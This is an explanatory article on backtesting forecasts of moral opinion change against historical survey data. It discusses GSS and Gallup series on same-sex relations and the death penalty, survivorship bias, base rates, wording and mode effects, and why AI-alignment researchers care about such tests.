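# Backtesting predictions of moral and opinion change against historical data

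## What a backtest of moral change is and what it is meant to show

A backtest of moral change tests how well a forecaster can predict changes in moral opinion. The tester picks a past date, gives the forecaster only information from before it, and scores the predictions against what happened afterward. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical rule or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). Traders have long tested their strategies on old prices before risking money on them, but applying the method to moral attitudes is newer. Part of the interest comes from artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who would like AI systems to serve the values people would hold after careful reflection. Nobody can observe those values directly, but surveys have recorded decades of actual change in moral opinion.

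### One question, seen from the year 2000

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 has only the answers to one survey question. Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of adults in the United States, have asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. The forecaster must predict what share of Americans will answer "not wrong at all" in 2020.

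The share changed little in the early part of the record. Smith (2011), in *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, put it at 10.7 percent in 1973 and 13.8 percent in 1991. It then jumped to 20.7 percent in 1993, reached 25.9 percent in 1996, and barely moved after that, to 26.4 percent in 2000. These percentages include people who answered "don't know" in the total. Without them, the share was 16 percent in 1991 and 29 percent in 2000, based on the unweighted counts in the General Social Survey's table for *homosex*, the survey's code for the question.

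A careful person could defend very different forecasts from these data. If the shift ended with the pause of the late 1990s, the forecast for 2020 is again 29 percent. A straight line from the 1973 figure through the 2000 figure reaches about 42 percent in 2020, while a line that starts in 1991 reaches about 57 percent. Measured the same way, the actual share was 57 percent in 2018 and 62 percent in 2021.

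There is no ordinary figure for 2020 because the pandemic forced the survey's organisers to redesign that year's round. NORC's *2016-2020 GSS Panel Methodological Primer* describes how they split it into new interviews with earlier respondents and a separate fresh sample. *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey* (Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells, 2023) reports that fieldwork for the fresh sample ran from December 2020 to May 2021, mostly online instead of face to face, and that the response rate fell from 59.5 percent in 2018 to 17.4 percent. The analysis found too little evidence to conclude that nonresponse had made the results much more biased, but it did not check whether answers had jumped unusually since earlier rounds. The new method could therefore explain some of the rise from 57 to 62 percent. A tester has to decide which number counts as the answer, preferably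 before seeing any forecasts.

The cutoff is the date at which the forecaster's information ends, which is 2000 in this example. The holdout period is the time after the cutoff, whose data the tester withholds from the forecaster. The outcome series is the set of repeated measurements that provides both the history before the cutoff and the results used to score the forecast. A baseline is a simple prediction rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster must beat to show skill. How good a forecast looks depends on which baseline the tester picks. A forecast of 50 percent misses the delayed 62 percent by 12 points, which is much better than the no-change rule, which misses by 33, but worse than the line from 1991, which misses by 5.

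Backtesting a language model involves another date, the model's knowledge cutoff, after which nothing should have entered its training data. This date may differ from the test's cutoff. A model trained on text up to 2022 may already contain the answer to a question about 2020, even if the tester tells it that the year is 2000.

Many of these tests use the GSS because it is designed to track a population over time. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, launched the survey in 1972 with money from the National Science Foundation, which is still its main funder. The survey ran almost every year until 1994 and has run every two years since, according to NORC's *50 Years of the General Social Survey*. Each round draws a new representative sample of adults and repeats a core of questions word for word (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020, *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*).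 It mostly does not follow individuals, so we can't tell from a rising share alone whether anybody changed their mind.

To run a backtest, a researcher chooses a question that people have been asked in the same words for decades, fixes a cutoff date, and gives the forecaster only the data up to that date. The researcher records the forecaster's prediction for a named later year alongside a baseline prediction, then measures the error of each against the later data. Because one good guess proves little, the researcher repeats the test with other questions and cutoffs.

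Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, backtested predictions for 63 moral questions from the GSS. They set cutoffs at 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 and predicted the results for 2018. Their method assumes that an opinion gains support when people can justify it better than its opposite with arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, such as appeals to harm or fairness. They compared this method with a no-change rule and a projection of past trends. From the 2010 cutoff, the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 19.9 for the argument method, 27.8 for the trend projection and 44.9 for the no-change rule. From the 2016 cutoff, the argument method and the trend projection had nearly equal errors of 6.4 and 6.5.

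However, the researchers knew more than somebody in 2010 would have. They had already used the theory to account for historical trends, so they knew roughly what it had to explain. In the same paper, they then published predictions for 102 opinions, for every second year from 2020 to 2030, before the next round of data came out. A live forecast like this cannot benefit from hindsight, but it may take a decade to score. Researchers can score a backtest immediately, though they must constantly guard against hindsight.

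### Why anyone wants the test

An AI system that does exactly what people ask can still fail to give them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should first work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

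This and similar proposals are based on idealized endorsement, which is what people would approve of if they were better informed and had reflected well, rather than what they approve of now or will approve of later.

Fred's case is easy because somebody can open the boxes, but most moral questions have no such check. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that "there isn't a little display built into the back of your neck" that shows what you would want. A team that built a system to work out idealized endorsement would have no known correct answers to test it against.

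Recorded history seems to offer a way to test predictions of moral change, because we know how past cases turned out. Yudkowsky recalled how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asked whether people today will look like barbarians in their turn. The hope was to extrapolate moral growth far enough to discover which practice that seems normal today is, like slavery, a crime. If a system given only the records of an earlier age could identify the accepted practices that later generations rejected, that would seem to be at least some reason to listen to it about the present.

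*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses history to address a different worry, value lock-in, in which AI systems entrench mistaken values. Developers usually train these systems on the preferences of people alive today, including their blind spots, and the systems then influence what many users believe. Qiu and colleagues therefore want systems to learn how moral views have changed, using text from nine centuries. One of their benchmarks, PG-Predict, gives an algorithm human preferences century by century and checks how closely the resulting model's values resemble those of later centuries. To compare values, they reduce each model's answers to 19 numbers, covering matters such as its choices in moral dilemmas, and compute how similar the two sets of numbers are. Similarity to more distant centuries carries more weight in the score, which they describe as a measure of progress.

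The preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) presents the most explicit version of the idea and tests language models on GSS questions, with mixed results. Ghenis proposes replacing the question "what are the correct values?" with "where are human values heading?" The second question is attractive because anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the next survey round, whereas philosophers have long argued about correct values without agreeing on how to check an answer.

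### Four different questions

The new question is easier to test because it differs from the original. Writers on the subject address at least four questions and easily shift from one to another.

- What do people think now? Gallup (2026) found in May 2026 that 62 percent of Americans regarded gay or lesbian relations as morally acceptable. A good survey answers this kind of question directly.
- What will people think? The predictions that Strimling and colleagues published for 2030 are an example. The answer does not exist yet, but it will, and it will take the form of another survey percentage.
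- What would people think after reflection? Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and sincerely gives as the reason that Steve hurts others. In truth Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at the plan once the hatred faded. On reflection Fred rejects the killing, even if the real Fred never gets as far as reflecting.
- What is right? Somebody who holds that slavery was wrong even in places where nearly everyone accepted it is making a claim about slavery. A count of opinions, past or future, would not settle it.

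"Forecasting" sometimes means estimating the answers people already give. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four language models on estimating how people in different countries answer 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. A model could be excellent at this without being able to predict how opinion will change.

Future opinion and idealized endorsement are easier to confuse, since both go beyond what people think today. Yudkowsky distinguished them. In his account, the extrapolation should include how people influence one another, but it may leave out social forces that people would not, on reflection, want to count. A forecast of the next survey has to include those forces, even if one of them is a slick advertising campaign that will move opinion by five points.

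Moral philosophers disagree about whether idealized endorsement can also differ from rightness. Yudkowsky was content to call the answer people would give after reflection the right one. Someone who thinks that even perfectly informed and thoughtful people could be wrong about morality will reject this, but may still regard idealized endorsement as the best guide available.

### From prediction to reflection

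*Simulating Values*, a book chapter on the same research project as the Ghenis preprint, proposes training models on surveys from past decades and testing whether a model with data up to, for instance, 1996 can predict the path of opinion up to 2021. If it can, researchers would use it to project the values humanity would reach after extended reflection, perhaps over a century and in a world without scarcity, and make that projection the target for AI. The chapter disclaims any attempt to find moral truth. But the model would be tested on predicting answers to a later survey and then used to predict the conclusions of a long reflection.

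The argument depends on two claims. The first is that the model predicts actual change in moral opinion. The second is that actual change tracks reflection, meaning that opinion tends to move toward what people would endorse if they were well informed and had thought the matter through. A backtest checks the first claim and assumes the second. Evidence on the second has to come from studying why opinion moved.

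A forecaster could correctly predict the total change in opinion on same-sex relations without knowing the reasons for it, including how much came from people changing their minds. Smith found that in 2010 half of Americans under 30 said such relations were "not wrong at all", compared with 18 percent of those aged 70 and over, and saw this generation gap as a major source of the national shift. Marsden and colleagues cite work finding that the arrival of younger generations and changes within generations both moved opinion on this issue in the same direction.

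### What "liberal" means in the data

The way survey researchers code answers can make the link between change and reflection look settled when it is not. To compare many questions at once, researchers need a common direction, and they usually report the share of people who give the "liberal" answer. *The social values of newly arrived immigrants in Sweden* describes how researchers recode questions to point the same way, with some naming that direction only after a statistical analysis. *Global directions of change in moral norms* covers 33 moral issues, and the researchers chose arbitrarily which opinion to code as positive on each one.

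Marsden and colleagues report that opinion in the GSS has moved toward liberal positions more often than toward conservative ones, with exceptions on crime, taxation and welfare. They also note that many of the survey's questions do not fit on a scale from conservative to liberal. Ghenis's list of liberal responses includes the views that most people can be trusted and that most people try to be fair, which plenty of conservatives also hold.

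So "liberal direction" is a label for one side of a question, and a rise in the liberal share does not by itself show moral progress. The scoring also does not depend on which side is tracked. If a tester reversed the coding of the GSS question and tracked the share of people who call same-sex relations wrong to any degree, the 29 percent in 2000 would become 71 percent, the 62 percent in 2021 would become 38 percent, and the no-change rule would still miss by 33 points.

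## Choosing which historical shifts to test on

American opinion on same-sex relations has moved unusually far. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, ranked 283 GSS measures by how much they changed between 1972 and 2018, and the question about same-sex relations came eighth. A tester looking for examples of moral change would naturally think of this shift, along with the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the acceptance of interracial marriage, partly because these changes lasted and most people now approve of them.

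Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from cases that passed some filter. For example, a trading strategy tested only on companies that still exist looks better than it was, because the data leaves out the ones that went bankrupt. A backtest of moral change has the same problem if it includes only shifts that people now remember as moral progress. A forecaster could get every case right by predicting today's view, without understanding the past. A language model trained on recent text could score very well this way.

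### Movements that looked like the future

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which banned the making and sale of alcoholic drink, in January 1919. They ratified the Nineteenth, which secured votes for women, 19 months later, in August 1920. A forecaster in 1920 would have had little reason to expect only one of them to last. An Oxford University Press text on the Prohibition debate describes Prohibition as more popular with the public than with elected officials, many of whom voted for the amendment expecting the states to reject it.

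Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas had helped write the Prohibition amendment. In 1930 he said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird reaching Mars with the Washington Monument in tow, according to Time's *Humming Bird to Mars*. Three years later Texas became the 23rd state in a row to vote for repeal, which was complete by December 1933.

Eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children, also had the support of the law and educated opinion. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, other states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*. Many supporters were progressive reformers who thought they were applying science. A forecaster in 1927 who assumed that society would follow its reformers would have wrongly predicted lasting support for eugenics.

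Neither case has good data on public opinion over time, because regular national polling began only in the mid-1930s. A tester would have to score forecasts against laws and votes, which are a rough guide to public opinion.

The death penalty has much better data. Gallup (2006) published its results back to 1936, when 59 percent of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder. Support was 68 percent in 1953 and fell to 42 percent in 1966, with 47 percent against. Executions also fell. History News Network counts 21 in 1963, one in 1966 and two in 1967, then none until 1977. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down most existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*, and many people thought this had ended capital punishment in the United States.

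Thirty-five states had passed new death penalty laws by 1976, according to The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016). Public support was back at 66 percent by April of that year and reached 80 percent in 1994. Support had fallen by two points a year between 1953 and 1966, so a forecaster with a 1966 cutoff who extended that trend in a straight line would have predicted 22 percent for 1976 and missed by 44 points. Predicting no change from 1966 would have missed by 24.

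Support has since fallen again. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reports that it stood at 49 percent in Gallup's latest poll, the first reading below half since 1971. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, points out that interviewing began the day after a botched execution in Tennessee, but support was already down to 52 percent a year earlier. So whether the opponents of 1966 were on the losing side depends on the end date the tester chooses. The no-change forecast from 1966 misses the 1994 figure by 38 points and the 2026 figure by only 7.

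Whether support for the death penalty has recently declined also depends on the poll. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, found 66 percent in favour in a mostly online Pew Research Center survey, up from 60 percent in 2021 but about the same as in 2020. When Pew ran online and telephone surveys at nearly the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Pew's online results therefore can't be compared directly with Gallup's telephone polls, and on their own they show no recent decline.

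### Issues that barely moved

A list of famous shifts also leaves out the issues on which opinion stayed put. Abortion is the best example because opinion on it once seemed to be moving. Smith's *General Liberalism and Social Change in Post World War II America* (1980) listed it among the subjects on which attitudes had moved most consistently in a liberal direction since the war. But in Hout's ranking of change from 1972 to 2018, abortion came only 237th of 283, and support for requiring gun permits came 251st. Average opinion on both had changed very little despite decades of political argument.

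Opinion can also shift after years of little change. In 1973, 20 percent of Americans wanted to legalize marijuana, and in 1987 only 17 percent did. Someone forecasting from those two figures would have had no reason to expect the 67 percent that Hout reports for 2018.

Even within one area of life, opinions can move in opposite directions. The share of Americans who call extramarital sex "always wrong" rose from 69 percent in 1976 to 84 percent in 2018, by Hout's figures, while acceptance of same-sex relations and premarital sex grew. A forecaster who expected sexual morality as a whole to relax would have been wrong about adultery.

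### Whig history

Choosing famous, successful moral revolutions to test a forecaster on is much like what historians call Whig history. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) criticised writers who sided with Protestants and Whigs, the English party associated with the power of Parliament, and who told the past as a story of progress leading up to themselves. Butterfield wrote that they tend "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful".

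Butterfield's remedy was to put events back into their own setting. In the chapter *The Underlying Assumption*, he describes Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, as a feudal document whose implications differed from those later readers took for granted, though it is easy to read as an early step toward modern liberty. Someone running a backtest can do the same by asking what people were arguing about at the cutoff, and what they thought the argument was about, before looking at how it ended.

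One can accept all of this and still believe in moral progress. Jack Haughton, a historian at Cambridge, argues that Butterfield defended a kind of progress that comes from the interaction of opposing parties and that no single party can define in advance.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that a tester can't tell whether moral change has a long-term direction by looking back from the present. He imagines a culture whose values drift at random on 26 scales, from racial equality to sexual purity. At any point in the drift, people will hold the values of their own time and tend to see earlier ones as worse. A list of past changes they approve of would therefore look like an arc of progress even though there was none. Schwitzgebel suggests checking whether values in many cultures keep moving in the same direction over centuries,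 and whether some values are hard to abandon once a society has adopted them. That would take a systematic survey of values, including failures and reversals.

### How often opinion moves in a liberal direction

Hout's study comes closest to such a survey for the recent United States. Hout started with every GSS question asked at least four times over at least 20 years, left out questions about other people, such as parents and spouses, and a few background characteristics, such as gender and region, and then combined some of the remaining 312 questions. Of the resulting 283 measures, 224 were opinions or attitudes. Most of the others covered behaviour or circumstances, such as reading a newspaper or being retired.

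Hout used the respondents' own politics to decide which answers were liberal. People in the GSS place themselves on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". If an answer was more common toward the liberal end, Hout counted a rise in it as a liberal trend. If the answers on a measure were almost unrelated to the scale, Hout counted the measure as having no political lean. Hout then compared the people born earliest with those born latest, and the earliest surveys with the most recent, using the comparison between surveys as a guide to change within generations.

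| Direction of change, 1972–2018 | Between generations | Within generations |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 62% | 51% |
| Conservative | 5% | 11% |
| No trend | 7% | 12% |
| No political lean | 26% | 26% |

These are base rates, meaning how often each outcome occurs across all the cases. A forecaster can exploit them without knowing anything about a particular issue. Someone who answered "liberal" for every opinion measure in the right-hand column would be correct on 51 percent of them. The same answer would be correct on 69 percent if the tester dropped the measures with no political lean, and on 82 percent if the tester also dropped those with no trend. A forecaster who gets the direction right 80 percent of the time on that last list has shown no skill, because always answering "liberal" would do slightly better.

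Neither column is exactly the base rate for a forecast of the raw share of people giving an answer, because that share reflects change both between and within generations. Comparing only the start and end of the period also hides reversals. Hout's appendix lists opposition to the death penalty as having no trend over the surveys, assuming the codes for "no lean" and "no change" are swapped, as they seem to be. But support in Gallup's polls rose by more than 20 points after 1972 before falling back.

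A forecaster at an early cutoff could not have known these base rates either. In 1980 Smith saw signs that the liberal shift had weakened over the previous decade. By 1992 James Davis, the founder of the GSS, was asking whether the liberal drift had reached a plateau. Much of the large shift in opinion on same-sex relations and marijuana came after that. A fair baseline for a 1992 cutoff would use the frequency of liberal trends up to 1992. The tester could report Hout's figures alongside it to show how much of a forecaster's accuracy the mix of outcomes alone explains.

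The rates may be changing again. Bedard (2026), in *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*, quotes Gallup's Megan Brenan as saying that the trend toward more permissive moral attitudes has "largely plateaued or pulled back in recent years".

### An invented example

Suppose one tester lists 20 famous moral disputes. Opinion became more liberal on 19 and did not change on the other. Another tester takes all 100 moral questions from a survey at the cutoff. Opinion became more liberal on 50 of these, became more conservative on 15, and hardly changed on 35.

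Both testers try the rule "always predict liberalization". They also try a forecaster with some real insight, who correctly calls about 80 percent of the liberal shifts and 60 percent of the conservative shifts and flat cases. (On the short list, the forecaster happens to get the one flat case right.)

| | Famous list (20 cases) | Full list (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| "Always predict liberalization" | 19 correct (95%) | 50 correct (50%) |
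| Forecaster with some insight | 16 correct (80%) | 70 correct (70%) |

The rule scores higher than the forecaster on the famous list. The forecaster gains one point by identifying the flat case but loses four by wrongly predicting exceptions among the liberal shifts. On the full list, the forecaster scores higher. A tester who used only famous cases would therefore keep the rule and reject the forecaster, even though only the forecaster could tell one issue from another.

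Dropping the cases where opinion stayed flat brings back much of the problem. On the 65 questions where opinion moved, the rule gets 50 right (77 percent) and the forecaster gets 49 (75 percent). The possible answers have to include "no real change", and the tester should decide before the test how small a movement counts as no change.

### Drawing up the list

Picking famous cases takes little effort and allows tests over centuries, and historians have studied these cases closely. It may be enough to show that a forecaster fails, since one that can't predict even the best-known shifts is unlikely to do well elsewhere. But success on such a list is almost no evidence of skill, for the reasons above.

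Taking every repeated item in a survey removes most of the tester's discretion. It gives proper weight to failures and to issues on which opinion stayed flat, and anyone can check whether the tester followed the rule. The tester still has to decide which items are moral, preferably without looking at the trends, and the choice of GSS items in Ghenis's preprint should be scrutinized in the same way. Many items also overlap. Hout's 283 measures, for example, include three versions of a question on health care, so they amount to far fewer independent cases.

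Even this selection has some survivorship bias, because a question can only meet Hout's requirement of four appearances over 20 years if the survey's organisers kept asking it. The GSS had 14 measures of racial attitudes in the 1970s. Answers to most of them were already quite liberal by 1980, and the organisers later replaced several with questions closer to current debates. An issue can therefore leave the data because people have stopped arguing about it. To limit this bias, a tester can select from the questionnaire in use at the cutoff and report how many of the chosen items have no later data.

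A third option is to test on the issues that people at the cutoff listed as disputed. Possible sources include party platforms, bills before legislatures and handbooks for debating clubs. An American list from 1917 would probably include Prohibition, women's suffrage, sterilization and capital punishment, with no indication of which causes would win. This method comes closest to a real forecaster's position and also works for periods before polling. However, it takes much more labour, and many issues will have no measured opinion to score against. The lists also leave out the concerns of people with no access to parties, legislatures or print.

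For tests on American opinion since the 1970s, the full set of moral survey items available at the cutoff seems the best choice. For earlier periods, lists of moral issues written at the time seem better, even if the tester has to settle for predicting laws instead of percentages.

### Questions nobody asked

Careful sampling can't capture changes in opinion on questions that nobody asked the public. Hout acknowledges that the 283 measures are not a random sample of opinions, and that the GSS covers the controversies of the early 1970s more thoroughly than later ones. The GSS did not ask about same-sex marriage until 1988, so a tester who sampled every item available in 1985 would have missed the change in opinion on it, which was one of the five largest in the set.

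The gap widens over longer periods. Someone listing disputes about the treatment of animals in Britain in 1800 could have included bull-baiting, since a bill to ban it failed in Parliament that year, but would not have included factory farming, which did not exist and hardly anyone could have imagined.

Good results on a full list of survey questions are therefore evidence about issues that people already regard as open. They are weaker evidence that forecasting could identify today's counterpart to slavery, as Yudkowsky hopes. Pollsters are unlikely to ask about a practice that hardly anyone disputes yet, so a forecaster would have to think of the question before predicting the answer.

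## Building an outcome series from decades of surveys

Testers score predictions against later survey results, but those results can be wrong about how attitudes changed. A change in the wording, the interview method or what people take a question to mean can shift a percentage even if nobody's attitude has changed. A forecaster who was right about the attitude will then get a bad score.

### Wording and question order

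In *Experiments in Wording Questions*, Rugg (1941) compared two ways of asking Americans about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62 percent said no. In a comparable sample asked whether the country should forbid them, 46 percent said yes. The results differed by 16 points, even though not allowing something means the same as forbidding it.

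The GSS has produced a much larger gap. In the 1980s it began asking some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, found that about a quarter answered "too little" for welfare and nearly two thirds did for assistance to the poor, a gap of about 39 points.

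Neither gap would harm a backtest if the wording stayed the same, but wording can change by accident. In 1988 the GSS began asking people whether they agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld 2023) explains that the word "should" was missing from 2006 to 2018, and that nobody noticed until 2020. Agreement was 67.6 percent in 2018 without the word and 64.4 percent in 2021 with it. A tester who joined the two versions would record a fall of 3 points, part of which may come from the wording and part from the pandemic changes to the survey.

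Correcting the series lowered Rosenfeld's estimate of the average rise from 1.88 to 1.67 points a year. The difference hardly matters for an opinion that rose from 11.8 percent in 1988 to 67.5 percent in 2022. But Rosenfeld found that the average GSS attitude moved only 0.34 points a year, so on a typical question an error of 3 points would equal about nine years of change.

The questions asked just before can also affect the answers. Gallup (2026) lists the firm's results on same-sex marriage back to 1996. Support was 33 percent in early March 2004, 42 percent in May and 32 percent in July. The question followed others about gay rights only in May. Gallup now keeps the two kinds of poll in separate tables, and a tester should do the same.

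### When the words stay the same and the meaning changes

The faulty marriage question has another problem. Its wording did not change between 2014 and 2016, but the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After that, someone who strongly opposed such marriages could still agree that couples "have the right to marry", because they legally had that right.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a survey question measures the same attitude in the same way across years or countries. Researchers usually test for it with several questions about one attitude and a model with a single underlying factor:

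answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Researchers can't observe the attitude directly, so they infer it from how answers to the questions correlate. The loading is how much an answer changes when the attitude changes by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose attitude is at zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer.

There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

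- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same attitude in every year, though the loadings and intercepts may differ.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly the attitude goes with something else, such as age.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then does a change in the average answer show a change in the average attitude.

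Most backtests compare averages, so they need scalar invariance. Suppose a survey measures tolerance with three questions, each scored from 0 to 10, and the average attitude in the first year is 5. The table shows two ways the overall average could rise to 6.

| Question | Intercept | Loading | First year | Later year: C's intercept rises by 3 | Later year: attitude rises by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
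| A | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.75 |
| Average | | | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The bottom row shows the same change in both cases, but in the first case nobody became more tolerant. People only began to answer question C differently, as they might after a court ruling. A tester can see the difference only in the individual questions, where a real change in attitude would have moved A the most and C the least.

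This check cannot distinguish a change in attitude from a rise in all three intercepts in proportion to their loadings. It also requires more than one question, so it cannot be applied to the single GSS question on same-sex relations. For that question, a tester can only see whether related questions moved at about the same time.

Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) tested widely used scales built from that survey, such as the traditional-to-secular values scale. They concluded that the scales were not comparable across the full range of countries and worked best among a small group of rich democracies.

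Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) replied to this kind of criticism in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. They argued that scales with fixed end points can fail the test for purely arithmetical reasons. If nearly everyone in a country gives the most tolerant answer, the answers vary little, so the questions correlate differently there even if people understand them the same way. They also found that national averages on the scales still correlated with other national characteristics as expected.

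Their first point matters for backtests because opinion on some questions has moved from near the bottom of the scale to well past the middle. A failed test is therefore a warning, not proof that the meaning changed. Their second point is less reassuring, because a scale can be accurate enough to separate Sweden from Pakistan and still be 5 points off for one country between two survey rounds. That error could decide which of two forecasters wins.

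### Did acceptance of same-sex relations fall after 2021?

The share of Americans who told the GSS that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" was 62.1 percent in 2021, 61.2 percent in 2022 and 54.7 percent in 2024. This would be the first large reversal in three decades, but it came just after the survey changed its methods, so a tester has to check whether the fall was real.

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to check. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The General Social Survey table lists 2,611 valid answers in 2021, which gives a standard error of 0.95 points. The 2024 round had 3,309 respondents, according to the survey's page for *modesequence*, the variable that records which kind of interview people were offered first. If the same proportion gave a valid answer as in 2022, there were about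 2,100 valid answers in 2024, and the standard error is 1.1 points. The 7.4-point fall then has a 95 percent margin of error of 2.8 points.

The real margin is wider, because the GSS samples people in clusters and weights their answers. If this doubles the variance, the margin becomes 4 points and the fall is between 3 and 11 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. Weighting may also shift the percentages slightly. Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives 61 percent for 2021, apparently after weighting.

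The mode of a survey, meaning whether people answer face to face, by telephone or online, is harder to rule out. The 2021 round of the GSS was mostly online. NORC's *What's New in 2024* explains that the 2022 and 2024 rounds used face-to-face interviews alongside web questionnaires. If people are franker about their disapproval when no interviewer is present, the return of interviewers should have raised the share expressing acceptance and hidden part of a real fall.

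| Year | Main GSS modes | GSS: "not wrong at all" | Gallup: "morally acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Face to face | 57% | 67% |
| 2021 | Web | 62% | 69% |
| 2022 | Face to face and web | 61% | 71% |
| 2023 | – | – | 64% |
| 2024 | Face to face and web | 55% | 64% |
| 2025 | – | – | 64% |
| 2026 | – | – | 62% |

The return of face-to-face interviews probably explains little of the decline. It could have lowered the share if web respondents are more accepting than people who agree to see an interviewer, but that drop should have appeared in 2022, when the interviews returned, and the share fell by only a point that year. Nearly all of the decline came between 2022 and 2024, when the design stayed the same. NORC offered the web questionnaire first to 57 percent of respondents in 2022 and 54 percent in 2024. Even if those respondents differed from the rest by 10 points, this shift would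 move the total by only about a quarter of a point.

NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* tested for mode effects directly by comparing answers to 163 questions by mode, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. It classed the question on same-sex relations as "less likely to be mode sensitive" and put the one on extramarital sex in the "likely" group. The result for same-sex relations is only weak reassurance, because the analysis used a strict threshold to account for testing so many questions and could have missed a difference of a few points. People also partly chose their own mode, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the mode from differences between the people who used it.

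*Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs in the General Social Survey* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger test, an experiment in the same round. NORC randomly assigned households to receive either a web invitation or an interviewer first, then offered the other mode to those who had not responded (in the web-first group, only to a sample of them). When the comparison included only people who used the first mode offered, 30 percent of the results differed significantly between the groups, some by more than 10 points. When it also included people who responded in the second mode, fewer than 4 percent differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and 83 percent were within 3 points of each other. So the order of the modes made little difference as long as the survey used both.

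That makes the 2022 and 2024 rounds fairly safe to compare with each other, but it doesn't show that either is comparable with the face-to-face rounds up to 2018. The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* split the 2022 and 2024 respondents into those interviewed face-to-face or by telephone and those who answered on the web, then reweighted both groups to match the same population. On 70 percent of 143 attitude questions, the face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the 2016–2018 results than the web answers were. Part of the apparent change since 2018 on those questions may therefore come from the web questionnaire, although real changes in opinion can also move answers away from the earlier results.

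Experiments on other surveys also suggest caution. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026) found that effects were usually below 0.2 standard deviations but tended to be larger for sensitive subjects and when only one of the modes involved an interviewer. Researchers would call 0.2 standard deviations small, but for a yes-or-no question on which 60 percent say yes, it is about 10 percentage points, which is more than the fall at issue.

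The best evidence that the fall was real comes from Gallup, which has asked about the morality of "gay or lesbian relations" every May since 2009, always by telephone and in the same words. The share answering "morally acceptable" averaged 70 percent in 2021 and 2022 and 64 percent from 2023 to 2025. If each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on this 6-point fall is a little under 4 points. The further drop to 62 percent in 2026 is too small to mean much by itself, especially since Gallup asked only about 750 people the question that year.

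Other surveys also show declines, though smaller ones. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2026. McCarthy's *Survey Shows Support for Same-Sex Marriage Declining* (2024) reports that the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) recorded 69 percent support in 2022 and 67 percent in 2023, and PRRI (2026) found 65 percent by 2025. In an essay, the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel described a sharp reversal since about 2020, with anti-gay bias rising by around 10 percent from 2021 to 2024. However, UnHerd's *Does the popularity of Heated Rivalry reveal acceptance or mask rising homophobia?* (2026) cites their essay as an example of researchers overselling their conclusions.

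The evidence suggests that most of the GSS fall was real, perhaps 5 or 6 points of the 7. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and a real fall of only 3 points would still fit the data. NORC advises users to say that changes seen in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect either changing opinion or changing methods. But no plausible correction would make the language model's prediction of 69 percent for 2024 accurate.

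### Inferring attitudes from old texts

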